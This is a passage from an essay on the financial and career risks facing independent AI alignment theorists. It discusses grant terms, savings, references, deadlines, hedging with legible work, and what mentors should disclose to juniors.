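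Early notice of non-renewal is cheaper. If the funder in the example announced its decision after nine months, researchers could start looking for work three months earlier and perhaps halve their unpaid search, which would save each of them $25,000. But the funder would have to judge them on nine months of work and would get less research in the last three months.

Paying for retraining costs the funder more. An independent researcher complained on LessWrong that project grants assume people can leave their work for a year, finish a project and go back. Someone who first needs a year of study will have been away for two years, which can end their old career. Suppose the funder gave everyone whose project failed $15,000 to spend three months learning to run experiments, and this got them a job after three months instead of six. Each researcher's loss would fall from $90,000 to $50,000. But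 the same $6 million would pay for only about 81 projects, so the funder would expect four successes instead of five.

Some of this money may already exist. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* mentions that other funders now make career transition grants on a large scale, though a theorist would need to check whether they pay for moves within the field as well as into it. An LTFF manager once considered "demo days", where grantees would present their work to other funders, but doubted there were enough funders to make it worthwhile, though there are many more now.

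### Starting with a job

Few theorists can choose their funder's terms, so they have to protect themselves mostly through their own plans. The safest plan in these accounts was that of a commenter on John Wentworth's 2021 post, who took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019 while working in industry. Like Richard Möhn, the commenter didn't want to move to another city for a research job. Their first original ideas were bad. They blogged about better ones for about a year and then applied to the LTFF, which rejected them but explained what was missing. Someone forwarded the application to other funders, and one of them offered a grant a few months later. The commenter left industry only then, with no gap in employment.

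The LTFF's rejection would have been an emergency for someone living on a grant. This commenter could treat it as advice, although they found it hard to follow in the time they had. Progress was slower than it would have been full-time, since ten hours a week for 15 months is about 650 hours, or four months of full-time work. The commenter also found such hobbies "pretty exhausting" alongside a job and children, and warned that some jobs leave no energy for them. This is one success story, and people who tried the same thing and drifted away had little reason to write about it.

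Spending a year or two as an engineer first takes longer but builds more career capital. The commenter who recommended this to Möhn conceded that it might not suit someone who only wanted to do theory. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, says that even theoretically minded newcomers should work with models regularly, and that coding matters much more for this than advanced mathematics.

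Savings from an engineering job also reduce some of the later risk. Someone who saves $20,000 a year for two years can then live on $3,500 a month for more than 11 months. But for a person who expects transformative AI within five years, two years is 40% of the time left. Newcomers may also find it harder to get an engineering job than in 2020, when Möhn's commenter made the suggestion.

### Someone to vouch for the work, and something to show

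AI safety employers put most weight on references from people who have worked with the candidate, so of these measures, a joint project probably has the best evidence behind it. It needn't take much of the senior person's time. For example, a software engineer who began full-time alignment research on 1 January 2026 is working with Wentworth on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth gives the engineer about a week of material to study. After enough of those weeks, Wentworth should be able to say a good deal about how the engineer thinks and works.

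A reference from a theorist is most useful for theory jobs, so a theorist who may want an experimental job needs an experimenter as a referee. They might take two months a year away from theory for a shared project like Thomas Kwa's work on the Go-playing system. Ngo advises people with little research experience to prioritize finding a good mentor, and points out that most of the best mentors don't work on alignment. So a professor in another field could supervise the project, if they were glad for the student to do something relevant to alignment.

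A theorist can also produce one thing a year that outsiders can judge, such as a proof, a paper or working code. This may take another month, and even people with secure jobs resent the time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might think "We can't be standing around writing." A commenter on Wentworth's post said that publishing also helps the research, because researchers can tell they are making progress when they get into a good conference and are cited there.

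But an academic format can distort the work. Oliver Habryka was glad to have funded Alexander Turner's theorems about power-seeking, but wrote in *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that he deeply regretted how formally Turner had presented them. The formality had helped get the work into a major conference, but it had also repeatedly led people to think the results were stronger than they were. Habryka believed Turner regretted it too.

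### A deadline with a default

A theorist can set a date to reconsider in an afternoon, but keeping to it is harder. James Lucassen's deadline in September 2023 passed without a decision. *Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI* describes how Lucassen repeatedly resolved to stop and choose something, then didn't know what to choose. The deadline didn't come with a plan for what to do if the answer was still unclear.

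A deadline works better if the theorist decides in advance what to do when it passes. Another commenter on Wentworth's post suggested trying for a fixed period and then looking for an ordinary job if income had not reached a set level. For example, a theorist could write down that if their grant isn't renewed by 1 June, they will apply for ten engineering jobs that month. Lucassen later concluded that people also need a limit when evaluating ideas. They should try hard to understand a respected view before rejecting it, but without a limit they can only end up accepting it or investigating it forever.

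A deadline can also stop good work too early. Alex Altair's timetable allows three years for the first paper, so a theorist who quits after one year for lack of a paper would still have been on schedule. A test before the three-year mark has to use other signs, such as whether another researcher has built on the work or whether the theorist can now explain why an old approach failed.

One reader of Wentworth's post had just given notice at work, had three years of savings and wanted to know as quickly as possible whether they were cut out for research. An experienced independent researcher told them to skim a range of research agendas and ask which looked most promising and where they could contribute. If the agendas all looked the same, they probably weren't suited to working independently. The test takes a few days and would have been more useful before they gave notice. Passing it doesn't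 show that someone will succeed, since plenty of people have confident opinions about research agendas.

When to start looking for a job also depends on savings. A person who needs six months to find a job and can live for two months without income has to start looking four months before the grant ends. On a six-month grant, this leaves two months for research. To put off the search until the grant ends, the same person would need six months of expenses, which is $21,000 at $3,500 a month and would take years to save from a modest LTFF stipend. Möhn saw that most such measures take money. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he wrote that he could have got more feedback on his research, but would have needed to buy the time for it. Theorists therefore do best to save before they start, or to ask for a higher stipend and explain why.

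### Does a way out lead people to easier problems?

Some theorists object that this hedging harms the research. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) explains why through three imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on something easier, gets results and keeps getting funded. It argues that after many such cases, most of the field is working on whatever produces results, whether or not it matters. Carol glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to start, turns back to something easier almost by reflex and finds a reason afterwards.

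Wentworth thinks that making progress on the central problems takes roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, which takes years of study to acquire. On this view, a theorist who promises a result that outsiders can understand every year has committed to working on easier problems.

tsvibt, who spent about a decade on these problems, agrees that they are hard to explain to outsiders and that people who work on them get less money, fewer jobs and less mentoring. But tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), also recommends keeping lines of retreat open and suggests some more legible work on the side. People sometimes make sacrifices out of grim determination, tsvibt thinks, when they could have been both happier and more productive without them.

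Wentworth offers no data, and Alice, Bob and Carol are invented. One reviewer on LessWrong wrote that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of the supposed avoidance was sensible because people were choosing problems they could make progress on. Another reviewer found the description of flinching insightful, but thought that researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity instead of aiming directly at the central problem.

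One reason to hedge is that financial insecurity can harm research. Abram Demski lost a good deal of research time to it in 2024, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. Worry about money can also affect judgement, and tsvibt warns researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators or funding. Someone who needs their funding renewed by June has a strong reason to hope so, and a year's savings would make it easier to find the idea's flaws.

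Experiments can improve theory too. Lucassen found that a weekend of coding did more than months of thinking. Ngo goes further and tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it leads to code or theorems, and that they will have to produce these themselves. Ngo makes an exception for work on how AI might cause a catastrophe, and thinks senior people with hands-on experience may be able to work at a higher level. Even so, Ngo was excited about Kosoy's mathematics and compared alignment theory to early astronomy, which once seemed to have nothing to do with events on Earth.

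As a rough illustration, suppose a theorist hedges by spending two months a year on a joint project and one month writing up a result for outsiders. Three years' worth of theory then takes four years, which means seven renewals instead of five on six-month grants. If each renewal has an 80% chance, a theorist who does only theory has a 33% chance of getting all five. If the extra work raises the chance of each renewal to 90%, the theorist who hedges has a 48% chance of getting all seven. Hedging makes finishing more likely if it raises the chance of each renewal above about 85%, but nobody has measured whether it does.

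This calculation assumes that both theorists work on the same question, which Wentworth doubts. Producing a yearly result for outsiders influences which question a theorist chooses, and a joint project may too. Savings and a deadline don't, and neither does starting theory as a hobby, because nobody is paying for results. A theorist who takes Wentworth's objection seriously can rely on these three and write for outsiders only when a result happens to suit them.

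Wentworth's example also shows why an exit path can help research on hard problems. Alice could stop because she had somewhere else to go. Otherwise, Wentworth suggests, she might have continued without progress until she burned out or lost her funding. More people can take on a hard problem if trying it doesn't commit them to it for life.

### What a mentor should tell people

Junior people usually hear about theory from someone who has made a living from it. Several comments on Wentworth's enthusiastic 2021 post were warnings. One commenter worried about people who long for the life they imagine an independent researcher has, but who lack the savings or family support to risk it. The commenter had at times been one of these people.

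tsvibt gives a good reason for being frank. A person who knows how much this research might cost them can simply say that they don't want to pay it. Otherwise they may take a vaguely related job and talk themselves into believing that it addresses the hard problems, which tsvibt thinks is bad for them and for the field. tsvibt's own advice is candid, telling readers that they will probably have to make sacrifices, that they may not be cut out for the work, and that it isn't a guide for people who mainly want a job. Ngo likewise expects success in theory to be rarer than in other alignment research, and isn't optimistic that any of the theoretical directions on Ngo's own list will work out.

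A mentor who recommends full-time theory should tell people, before they give up a job or a university place:

- what happened to everyone the mentor has previously encouraged to do theory, including those who left the field
- who is likely to pay for the work, for how long, and what the mentor would do if the money stopped
- whether the mentor will see enough of the work to write a detailed reference
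- whether the junior researcher can publish the work and show it to employers
- whether the mentor benefits, for example by getting help with their own agenda

Mentors should also admit that nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds. A grantmaker who read the LTFF's 2023 payout report wrote that the success rate of the fund's training grants would affect how often they recommended independent research. The fund's informal checks looked encouraging, but it had little information on what happened to grantees several years later.

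Frank warnings about the odds of failure also deter cautious people and people without money, who may be no less able than the rest. The field depends on a few successes, so losing one exceptional theorist could matter a great deal. This seems a better reason to offer longer grants and retraining money than to withhold the warnings, because people who learn the odds only after leaving a job are just as likely to fail and have fewer ways to respond.

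### Does the advice depend on where someone starts?

A recent graduate with no work history gains most from a job. A year or two of engineering, with theory in the evenings, provides savings, a manager who can write a reference and a record that employers outside AI safety understand. A graduate who can't get such a job, or thinks there is too little time for one, is better off looking for a supervised project before a solo grant, even if the topic isn't their first choice. A deadline alone gives such a graduate little protection, because they would have almost nothing to go back to when it arrived.

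A former engineer or scientist already has much of this and mainly needs to keep it from losing value. Their deadline should fall while former colleagues still remember their work, perhaps after 18 months or two years, and they should keep their programming current with an occasional joint experiment. They can spend most of their time until then on a hard problem that may produce nothing to show. Of the three, they least need a yearly paper, so they have the least reason to let one influence their choice of problem.

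A salaried theorist can save each month and may have colleagues who can vouch for them, but can lose all their income through one decision about the organisation's strategy. When they accept the job, they could ask for several months' notice or severance pay and agree on what they can publish. This would help more than a personal deadline, which gives little protection against such a decision. They also need at least one referee outside the organisation, because when an employer gives up on theory, their closest colleagues may be looking for the same few jobs.
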